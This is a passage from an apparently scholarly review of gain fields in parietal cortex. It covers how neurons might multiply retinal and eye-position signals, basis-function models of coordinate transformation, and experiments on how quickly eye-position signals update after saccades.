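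Navarro and colleagues' own model also relies on timing, but its input units already have gain fields, so it addresses how a readout could learn to use gain fields and leaves open where they come from. With the standard learning rule, the model succeeded when the gain fields were peaked but failed when they were monotonic, which is the more common kind in areas 7a and LIP. The rule even degraded connections that the modellers had set correctly beforehand. Modified versions of the rule solved the problem.

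### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Firing rates that look multiplicative do not show that a neuron multiplies its inputs. *Mechanism of gain modulation at single neuron and network levels* (Brozović, Abbott and Andersen, 2008) describes a simulated neuron that adds a bell-shaped visual signal to a signal that varies linearly with eye position, then raises the sum to the power 3.4. Its tuning curves look much like those of a neuron that multiplies the two signals.

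They also derived a test. Let *R* be the firing rate and *x* and *y* the two variables that affect it, such as target location and eye position. The test compares *R* with

*G* = (∂*R*/∂*x*)(∂*R*/∂*y*) / (∂²*R*/∂*x*∂*y*)

The numerator of *G* measures how steeply the rate changes with each variable, and the denominator measures how much a change in one variable alters the cell's sensitivity to the other. If the cell multiplies, then *R* = *f*(*x*)*g*(*y*). The numerator is *f*′*g* × *fg*′, the denominator is *f*′*g*′, and *G* equals *R* exactly. If the cell adds first and then applies a function *F*, then *R* = *F*(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)) and *G* = (*F*′)²/*F*″. When *F* raises the sum to a power *p*, *G* is *p*/(*p* − 1) times *R*, which is 42% too high for *p* = 3.4. When *F* is an exponential, *G* again equals *R*, and no analysis of firing rates can separate the two mechanisms.

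For a sigmoid hidden unit, *G*/*R* is (1 − *R*)/(1 − 2*R*), where *R* is a fraction of the maximum rate. *G* is about 6% too high when the unit fires at 5% of its maximum rate, 12.5% too high at 10%, and 75% too high at 30%. Such a unit would be hard to tell from a true multiplier at low firing rates but easy at moderate ones.

*G* is hard to calculate from recordings because it requires so many measurements. Calculating it directly on an 8 × 4 grid would require measuring a cell's response to 153 combinations of the two variables. Interpolating between the points of a 9 × 5 grid reduces this to 45, but every measurement is noisy. Brozović and colleagues did not believe that the recordings available in 2008 could distinguish the two mechanisms.

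### Circuits that multiply

Connections among the neurons could also produce the multiplication. *A model of multiplicative neural responses in parietal cortex* (Salinas and Abbott, 1996) describes a network in which neurons with similar preferred locations excite one another and neurons with different ones inhibit one another. Visual and eye-position signals add at each neuron, but the connections make the network's responses close to the product of the two signals.

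A simplified network shows how this can happen. Its neurons have preferred locations spaced around a circle, and each fires at a rate equal to its total input, or not at all if the total is negative. The outside input consists of an eye-position signal *E*, which is the same for every neuron, and a weak visual signal, 0.1 cos *d*, where *d* is the distance between the neuron's preferred location and the light. Each neuron also receives the average of the other neurons' rates, weighted by 4 cos *D* − π, where *D* is the distance between the two preferred locations. These connections are excitatory up to about 38° and inhibitory beyond that. The network settles at the following rates:

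| Distance from preferred location to light | Outside input, *E* = 1 | Outside input, *E* = 2 | Firing rate, *E* = 1 | Firing rate, *E* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| 60° | 1.05 | 2.05 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 120° | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |

The change in eye position adds 1 to every neuron's input, but it roughly doubles the firing rates and leaves silent neurons silent. The visual signal determines where the hill of activity forms, and the connections determine its shape. Because each active neuron's rate is proportional to its total input, doubling all the outside input would exactly double every firing rate in the hill. Most of that outside input is the shared eye-position signal, so doubling this signal alone has nearly the same effect.

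With connections this strong, though, a hill forms even when there is no light. A realistic network would need weaker connections or a stronger visual signal, and would probably multiply less exactly.

Gain can also change within a single cell. Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002), in *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, recorded from neurons in slices of rat somatosensory cortex, the region that processes touch. Neurons in a slice receive little input from their neighbours, so they used a computer to simulate the heavy input a neuron receives in a living brain. The standard level was 7,000 excitatory and 3,000 inhibitory spikes per second, whose effects roughly cancelled. They then injected a steady current to drive the cell and measured how its firing rate rose with the current.

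More background input made the neurons less sensitive to current. In one cell, each additional nanoampere raised the firing rate by 34.4 spikes per second with no background input, 25.2 at the standard level, 17.5 at double that level and 12.7 at triple. This slope, the gain, fell consistently in 15 of 18 neurons, and on average it changed by more than a factor of two over this range.

Background input has two effects on a neuron. It opens channels in the cell membrane, which lets current leak out, and it makes the input fluctuate. Researchers had often assumed that the leak alone would divide the firing rate, since a given current produces a smaller voltage in a leaky cell. But a leaky cell also responds faster. In a standard simplified neuron with membrane resistance *Ρ* and capacitance *C* (its capacity to store charge), the firing rate at high currents is approximately proportional to

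(*A* + *IΡ*) / *ΡC* = *A*/*ΡC* + *I*/*C*

where *I* is the driving current and *A* is a constant. Resistance drops out of the term that contains the current, so a leak shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. Chance and colleagues confirmed this in eight neurons. When they increased only the fluctuations, firing rates rose, and they rose most where the cell had been firing slowly. In combination, the shift offsets this extra firing at low currents, and the result is a shallower slope.

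This mechanism could produce a parietal gain field only if turning the eyes away from a cell's preferred direction increased the cell's excitatory and inhibitory background input together. The slice experiment did not involve eye position, so it shows only that cortical neurons can change gain in this way. The mechanism would fit the large group of parietal cells whose background firing stays steady while their visual response changes, since it alters a cell's sensitivity without making it fire.

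Brozović and colleagues used a related mechanism in a network trained to convert a sound's location from head-centred to eye-centred coordinates. Each unit's activity depended on both the sum and the variance of its inputs, which let it multiply approximately. However, the units multiplied only over part of their range, and they could also produce gain fields by adding.

### What the resemblance explains

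Philosophers disagree about whether a network whose hidden units resemble neurons thereby explains anything about the brain. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan 2011) argues that a computational model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it describes the mechanism responsible. A model that doesn't describe the mechanism may still describe or predict the data accurately, but it doesn't explain them. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (Chirimuuta 2013) quotes Kaplan's test, which requires the variables in the model to correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations among the variables to correspond to causal relations among those components. A model can pass in part, and Kaplan accepts that useful models leave things out, but he holds that, other things being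 equal, more accurate detail makes a better explanation.

According to Chirimuuta, Kaplan uses three case studies meant to show that neuroscientists improve their explanations by adding biological detail as they discover it. The Zipser-Andersen model is one of these, not an example of failure, and the other two are models of the nerve impulse and of receptive fields in the retina. Kaplan's bibliography fits this description, since it includes papers on the reward-trained network and on Salinas and Abbott's recurrent network, as well as those by Chance and colleagues and by Brozović and colleagues.

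By Kaplan's standard, only some parts of the original network map onto the brain. Its inputs correspond to known types of cell in area 7a, and its hidden units resemble another type. Back-propagation has no known counterpart in the brain, and Andersen and Zipser found no cells in their recordings that matched the output units. They suggested that such cells might lie in another area, or that single cells might never represent head-centred location, which would show only in where the eye or finger finally points. The sigmoid's approximate multiplication may or may not match what happens inside a parietal neuron.

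Chirimuuta replies that some models in neuroscience are "interpretative" rather than mechanistic. They explain why neurons have the properties they do, by showing what those properties are good for in processing information, whereas a mechanistic model describes how a system works. An interpretative model can omit most of the biology and still be just as good an explanation. Chirimuuta's main example is normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of a group of neurons. Many circuits appear to perform this operation through different biological mechanisms, so the details of any one mechanism do little to explain why the operation is so common. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), describes a similar kind of explanation, which identifies the mathematical function a system computes and shows how, in the system's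 normal environment, computing it amounts to exercising a capacity such as locating an object.

Gain fields fit Chirimuuta's argument fairly well, although the argument does not rest on the parietal network. Sigmoid units, recurrent connections and background input can all produce something close to a product, and a readout that receives only firing rates need not depend on which mechanism produced it. The claim about purpose is the weak point. A network trained to change coordinates developed gain fields, which makes it plausible that parietal cells have them for the same reason. But the monotonic version of the task did not require them, and gain fields also occur in brain areas with other functions.

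Suppose a successful version of Brozović and colleagues' test showed that parietal cells add their inputs and that a curved response produces their gain fields. On Kaplan's view, a model that included this fact would explain the cells better than one that simply multiplied the inputs. On Chirimuuta's view, an explanation of why the cells have gain fields could stay the same, as long as the responses were close enough to a product for the readout to work.

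## How a weighted sum of basis functions changes coordinates

A readout that adds up products of retinal location and eye position can compute quantities that none of the products supplies alone. Two identities from school trigonometry give a small example:

cos(*r* + *e*) = cos *r* cos *e* − sin *r* sin *e*

cos(*r* − *e*) = cos *r* cos *e* + sin *r* sin *e*

Suppose one unit's activity is cos *r* cos *e* and another's is sin *r* sin *e*. A light lies 30° to the right of gaze (*r*), and the eyes point 20° to the right (*e*). The first unit's activity is 0.866 × 0.940 = 0.814, and the second's is 0.500 × 0.342 = 0.171. A readout that subtracts the second from the first gives 0.643, the cosine of the light's head-centred angle, 50°. A readout that adds them gives 0.985, the cosine of 10°.

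The sum is useful when the target is a sound, which the ears locate relative to the head. If the sound is at 30° in head-centred coordinates, subtracting the 20° eye position gives its eye-centred location, 10°. Both outputs use the same two units with different weights.

Neither unit settles the answer alone. The first unit's activity is also 0.814 when the light lies 30° to the left of gaze, although the light is then 10° to the left of straight ahead instead of 50° to the right. Only the second unit, now at −0.171, distinguishes the two cases. (Firing rates cannot be negative, so this is arithmetic and not yet a model of a neuron.)

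Two more products, sin *r* cos *e* and cos *r* sin *e*, let the readout prefer any head-centred location *a*₀:

cos(*r* + *e* − *a*₀) = cos *a*₀ (cos *r* cos *e* − sin *r* sin *e*) + sin *a*₀ (sin *r* cos *e* + cos *r* sin *e*)

For a preferred location of 40°, the weighted sum for the light in the example is 0.766 × 0.643 + 0.643 × 0.766 = 0.985. This is correct, because the light is 10° from the preferred location and cos 10° = 0.985.

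A cosine is much broader than a typical receptive field, but a sum of cosines of different frequencies can form a narrower hill. A weighted sum of a constant and cos *n*(*r* + *e*), for *n* from 1 to 7, can match a Gaussian with a σ of 18° to within 2% of its peak. Each of these cosines splits into two products, as above, so 14 products and a constant are enough for a bell-shaped head-centred receptive field. Sines and cosines are the best-known basis functions, but many other sets also work.

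### One population, two reference frames

Pouget and Sejnowski propose that parietal neurons are such a set. A motor command *M* would then be a weighted sum of their responses *B*ᵢ, with the strengths of the connections as the coefficients *c*ᵢ:

*M*(*r*, *e*) = Σ *c*ᵢ*B*ᵢ(*r*, *e*)

In their simulation each response is a Gaussian of retinal location multiplied by a sigmoid of eye position:

*h*ᵢ = exp(−(*r* − *r*ᵢ)² / 2σ²) / (1 + exp(−(*e* − *e*ᵢ) / *T*))

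The preferred retinal locations *r*ᵢ run from −60° to 60° in steps of 12°, and the midpoints *e*ᵢ of the sigmoids run from −40° to 40° in steps of 8°. There are 11 of each, and every combination has its own unit, so there are 121 units. All units have a σ of 18° and a *T* of 8°. When a light is 30° to the right of gaze and the eyes are 20° to the right, the unit with *r*ᵢ = 12° and *e*ᵢ = 8° has an activity of 0.607 × 0.818 = 0.496. If the eyes turn to 20° left and the light stays at the same place on the retina, the unit's activity falls to 0.018.

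Pouget and Sejnowski trained two output units on these 121 responses. One was supposed to respond as a Gaussian of head-centred location and the other as a Gaussian of retinal location, both with a σ of 18° and a peak at zero. The training set paired 21 retinal locations between −40° and 40° with 21 eye positions between −20° and 20°, giving 441 examples. After each example, the delta rule changes every weight in proportion to the output's error and the activity of the unit concerned:

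Δ*w*ᵢ = *η*(*o*\* − *o*)*h*ᵢ

Here *o* is the actual output, *o*\* is the correct one and *η* sets the speed of learning. Training continued until both outputs were, on average, within 3% of the correct values. In a shorter account of the same model, *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, Pouget and Sejnowski accepted an error of 5%.

A unit with *r*ᵢ = 0° and *e*ᵢ = −40° is already close to the eye-centred output, because its gain stays between 92% and 100% of the maximum over the trained eye positions.

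The head-centred output is harder to construct. Subtracting a unit whose sigmoid midpoint is at +8° from one whose midpoint is at −8° leaves a response that is largest when the eyes look straight ahead. The difference between the two gains is 0.46 at 0° and 0.15 at 20° to either side. With *r*ᵢ = 0° for both units, the pair responds most when *r* and *e* are both near zero. Other pairs can respond most at other points along the line *r* + *e* = 0, such as when the light is 24° to the left on the retina and the eyes point 24° to the right. If many such pairs have equal weights, their total depends almost entirely on *r* + *e*. It forms a head-centred hill with a σ of about 24°, and the delta rule can find less regular weights that bring σ closer to 18°.

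Pouget and Sejnowski got identical results with a second set of units, whose gains were zero up to a threshold and then rose in a straight line without levelling off. Gains of this kind can also form a local hill. For example, gains with thresholds at −8°, 0° and 8° and weights of 1, −2 and 1 add up to a triangle centred on 0°. Gain fields therefore only need to level off at zero, as long as their thresholds cover the range of eye movements. This matters for the comparison with real neurons because the evidence that their firing levels off at the top was only indirect.

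Pouget and Sejnowski conclude that the two reference frames coexist in the population "on equal footing", and that any number of others are implicit in it. The superior colliculus could read eye-centred locations from these neurons to move the eyes, and the premotor cortex could read head-centred locations to guide a reach. The model cannot explain how an animal looks at two remembered targets in succession, because the first eye movement makes the stored retinal location of the second target out of date, and an output that uses only eye-centred coordinates cannot correct it. Pouget and Sejnowski suggest adding a mechanism that shifts the hill of activity when the eyes move.

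Pouget and Sejnowski are less consistent about what the units encode than about the mathematics. In the shorter paper, they write that neurons in such a scheme "do not encode the head-centered locations of objects" but compute functions of the inputs. Later in that paper, they write that the units "encode a position in several frames of reference simultaneously". These statements are compatible if the second means only that readouts can extract the position from the population in several frames. None of the 121 units provides a head-centred location on its own.

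### Which responses form a basis

Pouget and Sejnowski give two conditions that the neurons must meet:

1. Retinal location and eye position interact nonlinearly.
2. The response is a nonlinear function of retinal location and also of eye position.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that functions form a basis set, but a very large number of functions that meet them do. In the recordings described earlier, most of the gain-modulated cells tested meet the first condition, but the evidence for the second is less direct.

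The appendix to the 1997 paper proves that products work. Two functions are orthogonal if the integral of their product is zero, in which case no multiple of one helps to approximate the other. A set of functions is complete, and so can serve as a basis, if the only function orthogonal to all of them is zero everywhere. Let the functions *G*ᵢ(*r*) be complete for retinal location and *S*ⱼ(*e*) for eye position, and suppose some function *f*(*r*, *e*) is orthogonal to every product of the two:

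∬ *f*(*r*, *e*) *G*ᵢ(*r*) *S*ⱼ(*e*) d*r* d*e* = 0

Integrating over *r* first gives a function of eye position, *g*ᵢ(*e*). By the equation, *g*ᵢ is orthogonal to every *S*ⱼ, so it must be zero at every eye position. Since *g*ᵢ(*e*) is the integral of *f* times *G*ᵢ at eye position *e*, *f* is orthogonal to every *G*ᵢ at each eye position and must itself be zero. The proof uses every pairing of *i* and *j*, which is why the model needs 11 × 11 units and not 11.

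Sums fail because they cannot approximate some functions at all. One is cos *r* cos *e*, taken over the full circle of both angles. Its product with any sum *D*(*r*) + *H*(*e*) integrates to zero, because the part with *D*(*r*) contains the integral of cos *e*, the part with *H*(*e*) contains the integral of cos *r*, and both integrals are zero. The best approximation to cos *r* cos *e* by a function of *r* plus a function of *e* is therefore zero everywhere. Adding more units does not help, since a weighted sum of such sums has the same form.

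Pouget and Sejnowski use a different counterexample, exp(−(*r* + *e*)²) sin(*r* + *e*), which also works. They wrongly state that any odd function (one that changes sign when both *r* and *e* do) would work. The function *r* is odd, but a sum reproduces it exactly. This mistake does not affect their conclusion.

The second condition excludes bell-shaped receptive fields whose gains vary linearly with eye position. A weighted sum of such responses always has the form *A*(*r*) + *B*(*r*)*e*, so for a light at a fixed retinal position *r*, the sum changes linearly with eye position *e*. But a head-centred neuron that prefers straight ahead should respond to a light at the point of gaze at 54% of its maximum when the eyes are 20° to the left, 100% when they are straight ahead and 54% when they are 20° to the right. A linear function that gives 54% at both outer positions also gives 54% in the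 middle.

### Maps and vectors

In the older alternatives, the parietal cortex represents the head-centred location itself. In a map code, each neuron responds to a limited range of head-centred locations, wherever the eyes point. The superior colliculus has a map of this type for the direction and size of the next eye movement. But in most parietal areas, few receptive fields stay fixed to the head.

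In a vector code, each neuron has a preferred direction **W**, and its activity is the projection of the head-centred location **A** onto that direction:

*o* = **W** · **A** = |**W**| |**A**| cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the two. If **W** has a length of 1 and points up and to the right at 45°, a target 20° right and 20° up gives an activity of about 28. A target 20° right and 20° down gives zero. Neurons in the motor cortex have cosine tuning of this kind for the direction of hand movements. Since **A** is approximately the retinal location **R** plus the eye position **E**, the activity of such a neuron is also **W** · **R** + **W** · **E**.

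The second form leads to three predictions about parietal neurons. Their response should rise in a straight line across the whole visual field, eye position should add to the response instead of scaling it, and the preferred directions for retinal location and eye position should match. The first two predictions conflict with the bell-shaped receptive fields and multiplicative gains in the recordings. For the third, Pouget and Sejnowski found only two cells with both measurements published, and in each cell the two preferred directions were opposite.

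The codes also differ in what a readout can obtain from them:

| Code | Activity of one unit | What a weighted sum can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Bell-shaped function of head-centred location | Almost any function of head-centred location |
| Vector | Straight-line function of head-centred location | Only straight-line functions of head-centred location |
| Basis functions | Bell-shaped function of retinal location times a sigmoid of eye position | Almost any function of retinal location and eye position |

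A head-centred map does not preserve where the light fell on the retina. A light 30° to the right of gaze when the eyes point 20° to the left has a head-centred location of 10° to the right, and so does a light 10° to the left of gaze when the eyes point 20° to the right. Looking at the light requires a rightward eye movement in the first case and a leftward one in the second, so a readout that moves the eyes would need more information than the map provides.

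Pouget and Sejnowski allow that later stages might average out the nonlinear parts of parietal responses, in which case a vector code would still be a good approximation of what the area computes. Vector codes also make addition and rotation easy, and Pouget and Sejnowski suggest that navigation areas may use them. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* describes such a code in the fruit fly. The activity across a row of neurons forms a sine wave, whose position stands for a vector's angle and whose height stands for its length. Shifting the wave by half a cycle reverses the vector.

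### General-purpose units and trained ones

Back-propagation fits the hidden units of the Zipser-Andersen network to one particular output. When that output is monotonic, the network's overall transformation is linear, and the hidden layer uses a vector code for head-centred location. A basis set is more general but needs more neurons. Zipser and Andersen used nine hidden units for two dimensions, whereas Pouget and Sejnowski used 121 for the horizontal dimension alone.

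A general set of basis functions makes learning easier. When an animal learns a new movement, only the weights from the basis units to the new readout have to change, and a simple rule such as the delta rule can find them without sending error signals back through earlier layers. The basis functions can develop through unsupervised learning.

Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003) show that the wiring can be simple if each unit responds to a very narrow range. For example, one unit might be active only when the light is 10° to the right of gaze and the eyes are 20° to the right. It connects to the output unit for 30° with a weight of 1 and to all the others with a weight of 0. If every combination of light and eye positions has a unit wired this way, the layer works as a look-up table. With broader tuning, many units are active at once and the weights are less obvious, but the principle is the same.

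They also identify two gaps in the 1997 model. It uses average firing rates, but a readout in the brain receives noisy ones. It also only computes head-centred location from retinal location and eye position, although the brain needs the reverse computation too, to predict where the source of a sound will appear on the retina.

Deneve, Duhamel and Pouget, in *A new model of spatial representations in multimodal brain areas*, address the second gap with two-way connections. Their network has three outer layers, for retinal location, eye position and head-centred location, and a two-dimensional hidden layer. The hidden unit at position (*l*, *m*) connects most strongly with unit *l* in the retinal layer, unit *m* in the eye-position layer and unit *l* + *m* in the head-centred layer. Each hidden unit adds its inputs, squares the total and divides it by a measure of the activity in the layer.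 It sends the result back to the outer layers, whose units do the same. Given a hill of activity in any two outer layers, the network produces the correct hill in the third within two rounds. A later version, which Pouget, Dayan and Zemel describe, also removes noise almost as well as is statistically possible.

The receptive fields of this network's hidden units can shift part of the way with the eyes. If the connections with the retinal and head-centred layers are equally strong, a field moves half as far as the eyes do. Stronger retinal connections make it more eye-centred, and stronger head-centred connections do the opposite. Deneve and colleagues found that changing this balance did not affect how well the network converted coordinates. An intermediate receptive field may therefore be a normal feature of a circuit that computes in several directions, rather than an unfinished step towards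 a head-centred one.

### The number of neurons required

A full basis set needs a unit for every combination of preferred values. If each variable requires *k* values and there are *d* variables, the total is *k*ᵈ. The simulation's 11 values per variable lead to these numbers:

| Variables | Units |
|---|---|
| Horizontal retinal location and eye position | 121 |
| The same, horizontal and vertical | 14,641 |
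| With horizontal and vertical head position | 1,771,561 |
| With hand position in three dimensions | 2,357,947,691 |

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. It also affects how much each extra unit improves accuracy. According to *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025), the worst-case error of the best set of *n* fixed basis functions typically shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of variables. Halving the error then takes four times as many units with two variables and 64 times as many with six.

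Choosing better units does not by itself solve this problem. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if all we know about a function is that it belongs to a class with this problem, such as a broad class of smooth functions, every approximation method faces the same limit, including deep networks. A method can avoid the limit only by exploiting some further structure in the function.

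A coordinate change can be broken down into steps, which takes fewer units. Suppose the brain has to combine four horizontal angles, for the retina, eyes, head and hand. Combining them all at once takes 11⁴ = 14,641 units. Adding eye position, then adding head position, then subtracting hand position takes three sets of 121, or 363, plus the units that hold the intermediate results. But each intermediate result is in a single reference frame, so later readouts lose access to the earlier frames. Pouget and Sejnowski had hoped to avoid this sequence of separate frames.

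One proposed compromise is for each brain area to combine a few variables and support two or three reference frames. The brain can also use fewer neurons by covering only the combinations of variables that its movements require. The matching eye and head gains in recordings suggest that it could replace separate eye and head positions with gaze direction. In one dimension, this reduces the number of units from 1,331 to 121, provided no readout depends on eye or head position separately. In their 2000 review, Pouget and colleagues add that dendrites, the branched fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, could implement a basis-function network.

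By 2003, Pouget and colleagues considered it "obviously implausible" that neurons depend on all stimulus variables and have evenly spread preferences. Every fix makes the theory less general. A realistic parietal population would therefore lie somewhere between a complete basis set and a hidden layer trained for one task. Neurons tuned to the combinations of variables an animal uses could look much the same whether they belonged to a basis set or a trained hidden layer.

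### Gain as a switch

Gain can also come from signals other than the position of a body part. Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*, models a task in which an animal sees a spot of light at a horizontal location *x*. The animal should look at the spot if the fixation point is red, and at the mirror-image location, −*x*, if it is green (an antisaccade). The colour determines the correct movement but contains no information about space.

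The obvious solution uses two populations of neurons with the same receptive fields. One is active only when the fixation point is red, and its connections send the eyes towards the spot. The other is active only when the fixation point is green, and its reversed connections send the eyes the opposite way. Salinas proved that neurons whose gain changes only partly between the two contexts can produce exactly the same average output.

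A small example shows why. One neuron fires 10 spikes per second on red trials and 5 on green trials, and another does the opposite. A readout needs 30 units of input from this pair on red trials and none on green trials. If it weights the first neuron by 4 and the second by −2, it gets 4 × 10 − 2 × 5 = 30 on red trials and 4 × 5 − 2 × 10 = 0 on green ones. In general, let *γ* be the gain in the less preferred context as a fraction of the gain in the preferred one. If *ŵ*₁ and *ŵ*₂ are the weights that would work for neurons that switch off completely, the weights for partial modulation are

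*w*₁ = (*ŵ*₁ − *γŵ*₂) / (1 − *γ*²) and *w*₂ = (*ŵ*₂ − *γŵ*₁) / (1 − *γ*²)

The second neuron in the example still fires on red trials, but its contribution is negative and cancels activity unnecessary for the movement. One could not infer this from its firing rate alone, because the effect depends on the readout's weights.

The neurons' gains must also differ in how they vary across contexts. If green halved the firing of both neurons, it would only halve the output, whatever the weights. With more than two contexts, linear gains are not enough, because every straight line is a combination of just two patterns, a constant and a slope. This is the counterpart of Pouget and Sejnowski's second condition.

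Partial modulation makes the output noisier. If the noise in each neuron is independent and equally strong, the variance of the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the example, this sum is 9 with complete switching, which needs one weight of 3, and 16 + 4 = 20 with partial modulation. In simulations with 60 gain-modulated neurons, the error in the eye movement was about double the error with complete switching once *γ* exceeded roughly 0.6.

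When contexts form a continuous range, gradual gain changes let a network handle contexts that were not used to set its connections. In a second task, the eyes had to move to *x* multiplied by a scale factor between −1 and 1. When each neuron's gain varied smoothly with the scale factor, Salinas set the connections using 8 locations and 8 scale factors, and the network was just as accurate when tested on 31 of each. When the gains for different scale factors were in random order, the network had no way to infer the correct movement for a new scale factor. Removing a quarter of the connections at random made the movements less accurate but did not ruin them.

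Salinas also tested whether the neurons have to multiply. The table gives the typical error in the scaling task, for five scale factors in random order and spots of light at locations between −15 and 15:

| How each neuron combines stimulus and context | Error |
|---|---|
| Multiplies them | 0.60 |
| Adds them | 6.3 |
| Adds them, subtracts a threshold and cuts off negative values | 0.50 |
| Adds them and applies a sigmoid | 0.62 |
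| Adds them and raises the sum to a power | 0.66 |

Plain addition fails, as expected from the proofs, but every nonlinear combination works about as well as a product. For this readout, it therefore makes little difference which of the mechanisms from the previous section produces the gain fields. Multiplication may still help with learning, because it sometimes allows simpler rules to find the weights.

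Salinas's version of the theory has weaker requirements than Pouget and Sejnowski's. The contexts can be separate conditions, and the receptive fields only have to support the movements the task requires. The number of combinations is still a problem because a colour, a sound or a recent event could each serve as the context, and each would need to affect the gains of many neurons.

Later models use gain to change what a network does while its connections stay fixed. In *Adaptive Behavior with Stable Synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2024), the activity of one network serves as readout weights. A second network multiplies this activity by the signals it reads out, so the output can adapt as quickly as the activity can change. In *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a separate controller changes what a network of artificial neurons on analogue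 hardware computes without rewiring it. The controller adjusts a small number of gains, each shared by a whole population of neurons.

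## Whether the brain uses gain fields to change coordinates

A readout of parietal neurons could locate a target relative to the head, but this does not show that any part of the brain computes that location. Gain fields might serve another purpose, such as directing attention, or they might be a side effect that no later stage depends on.

### Whether gain fields update in time

People and monkeys typically hold their gaze for about 300 ms between rapid eye movements, or saccades. If a gain field still reflected the old eye position during that time, a readout based on it would give the wrong location relative to the head. For example, if the eyes have just moved from straight ahead to 20° right and a light appears 10° to the right of gaze, the light is 30° to the right relative to the head. A readout using the outdated gains would put it at 10°.

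Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012) tested this in LIP by flashing lights in monkeys' receptive fields soon after a saccade. They expressed each response as an index:

(*V* − *V*new) / (*V*old − *V*new)

Here *V* is the response to the flash, and *V*old and *V*new are the cell's steady responses at the old and new eye positions. If a cell fires at 40 spikes per second at the old position and 20 at the new one, a response of 35 gives an index of 0.75, so the gain still mostly reflects the old position.

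According to *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion*, the new eye position did not reliably affect the responses until at least 150 ms after the saccade. Xu and colleagues concluded that the brain cannot use LIP gain fields to locate a target before then. They suggested that the gain fields instead provide feedback after each movement, which helps recalibrate the brain's internal copies of its eye-movement commands. *The Need for Speed* (2012), a commentary on the experiment, also concludes that the gain fields change too slowly to help compute targets for upcoming saccades.

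The delay may not apply to the whole brain. In MST, a neighbouring area that responds to visual motion, the new eye position affected visual responses almost as soon as the eyes reached it.

Morris, Kubischik and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System*, also found a faster signal in LIP. They recorded 290 neurons in LIP, VIP, MT and MST while monkeys made 10° saccades in near darkness. For each saccade, they separated the neurons that fired more at the new eye position from those that fired less. Activity in the neurons that fired less dropped about 50 ms before the eyes moved. Activity in the neurons that fired more rose briefly before the saccade but took about 150 ms after it to settle. The difference between the two groups gave an eye-position signal that started to change before the saccade and finished changing shortly after it.

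A second experiment used 40° saccades along the direction in which each neuron's firing changed most. The overall result was the same, but in LIP the signal changed only after the saccade, as Xu and colleagues had found. Morris and colleagues point out that the sample included only 24 LIP neurons, and that saccade-related bursts may have hidden an earlier change.

Morris and colleagues also had a reason to think that the brain uses the signal. When a light flashes in the dark just before a saccade, people see it too far in the direction of the saccade, and when it flashes just after, they see it too far the other way. Morris and colleagues simulated a brain that adds the light's retinal location to the eye position indicated by their recordings. The simulated brain made the same errors. The errors were largest, about half the length of the saccade, when the light flashed as the saccade began.

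Matching errors are better evidence that the brain uses a signal than the signal's accuracy would be, because a system that ignored the signal would be unlikely to share its errors. But this comparison is between neurons in monkeys and reports from people in earlier experiments. It also depends on an adjustable delay between the flash and the moment the brain combines it with eye position. For one of the two sets of human data, the best-fitting delay was negative, as if the brain had combined the two before the flash.

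### What decoding can establish

Graf and Andersen (2014), in *Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, decoded eye position, meaning that they estimated it from the recorded activity of 343 LIP neurons. They recorded these neurons in 51 groups of about seven. Each monkey looked at one of nine points on a grid, remembered a flash in one of eight directions and, after a delay, looked there in complete darkness. Graf and Andersen used the number of spikes each neuron fired to calculate the probability of each starting position, each saccade direction and each of 25 final positions, assuming that the neurons fired independently.

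The activity predicted all three accurately before, during and after the saccade. A selected set of 20 neurons did nearly as well as much larger sets, but the groups of neurons recorded together did considerably worse. Graf and Andersen concluded that LIP gain fields update "almost instantly", which contradicts Xu and colleagues.

Graf and Andersen could have obtained their results even if gain fields update late. They describe the signal for the final eye position as a combination of the signals for the starting position and the saccade direction. If the activity indicates that the eyes started 8° to the left and moved 8° to the right, a decoder can compute that they now point straight ahead, even if every gain field still reflects the old position. The starting position remained about as easy to decode after the saccade as before it. Graf and Andersen interpret this as a memory of where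 the eyes had been, but gain fields that update late would have the same effect for a short time.

The experiments also measured different things. Xu and colleagues measured how eye position scales the response to a light flashed in the receptive field just after a saccade, when a readout would need the correct gain. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Graf and Andersen flashed lights there at that time.

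The two decoding results also suggest different sources for the errors people make in locating flashes. Morris and colleagues found a signal that lags behind the eyes and could explain these errors. Graf and Andersen found no loss of accuracy around the saccade and suggested that the errors arise outside LIP.

Graf and Andersen describe their measure as the information "available in principle to a downstream neuron". A real neuron would also need suitable connections to use it, so successful decoding shows only that the brain could use the information. If decoding fails, that rules out only the kinds of readout the experimenter tried.

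### A model that reproduces both results

Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, built a model of LIP in which both findings hold. It contains two populations of gain-modulated neurons, each with 40 × 40 units for different combinations of stimulus location and eye position. One population receives a proprioceptive signal, which comes from sensors in the eye muscles and arrives 120 to 250 ms late. The other receives a corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command to move the eyes, which builds up over the 50 ms before a saccade and then fades.

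They simulated 20° saccades and trained a readout to estimate eye position from a weighted sum of all the neurons' activities. It estimated the current eye position accurately and could also predict the upcoming one. It did about as well with only the population that had the corollary discharge. The index for the other population closely matched the one that Xu and colleagues had measured in LIP. On this account, Xu and colleagues picked out the late neurons because they selected those whose firing consistently followed eye position, whereas the decoders could also use neurons that carry information about the planned movement.

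Stocks and Hamker chose the model's delays to imitate the recordings by Xu and colleagues, so the match with those recordings is not independent evidence for the model. The model does show that the two results are compatible.

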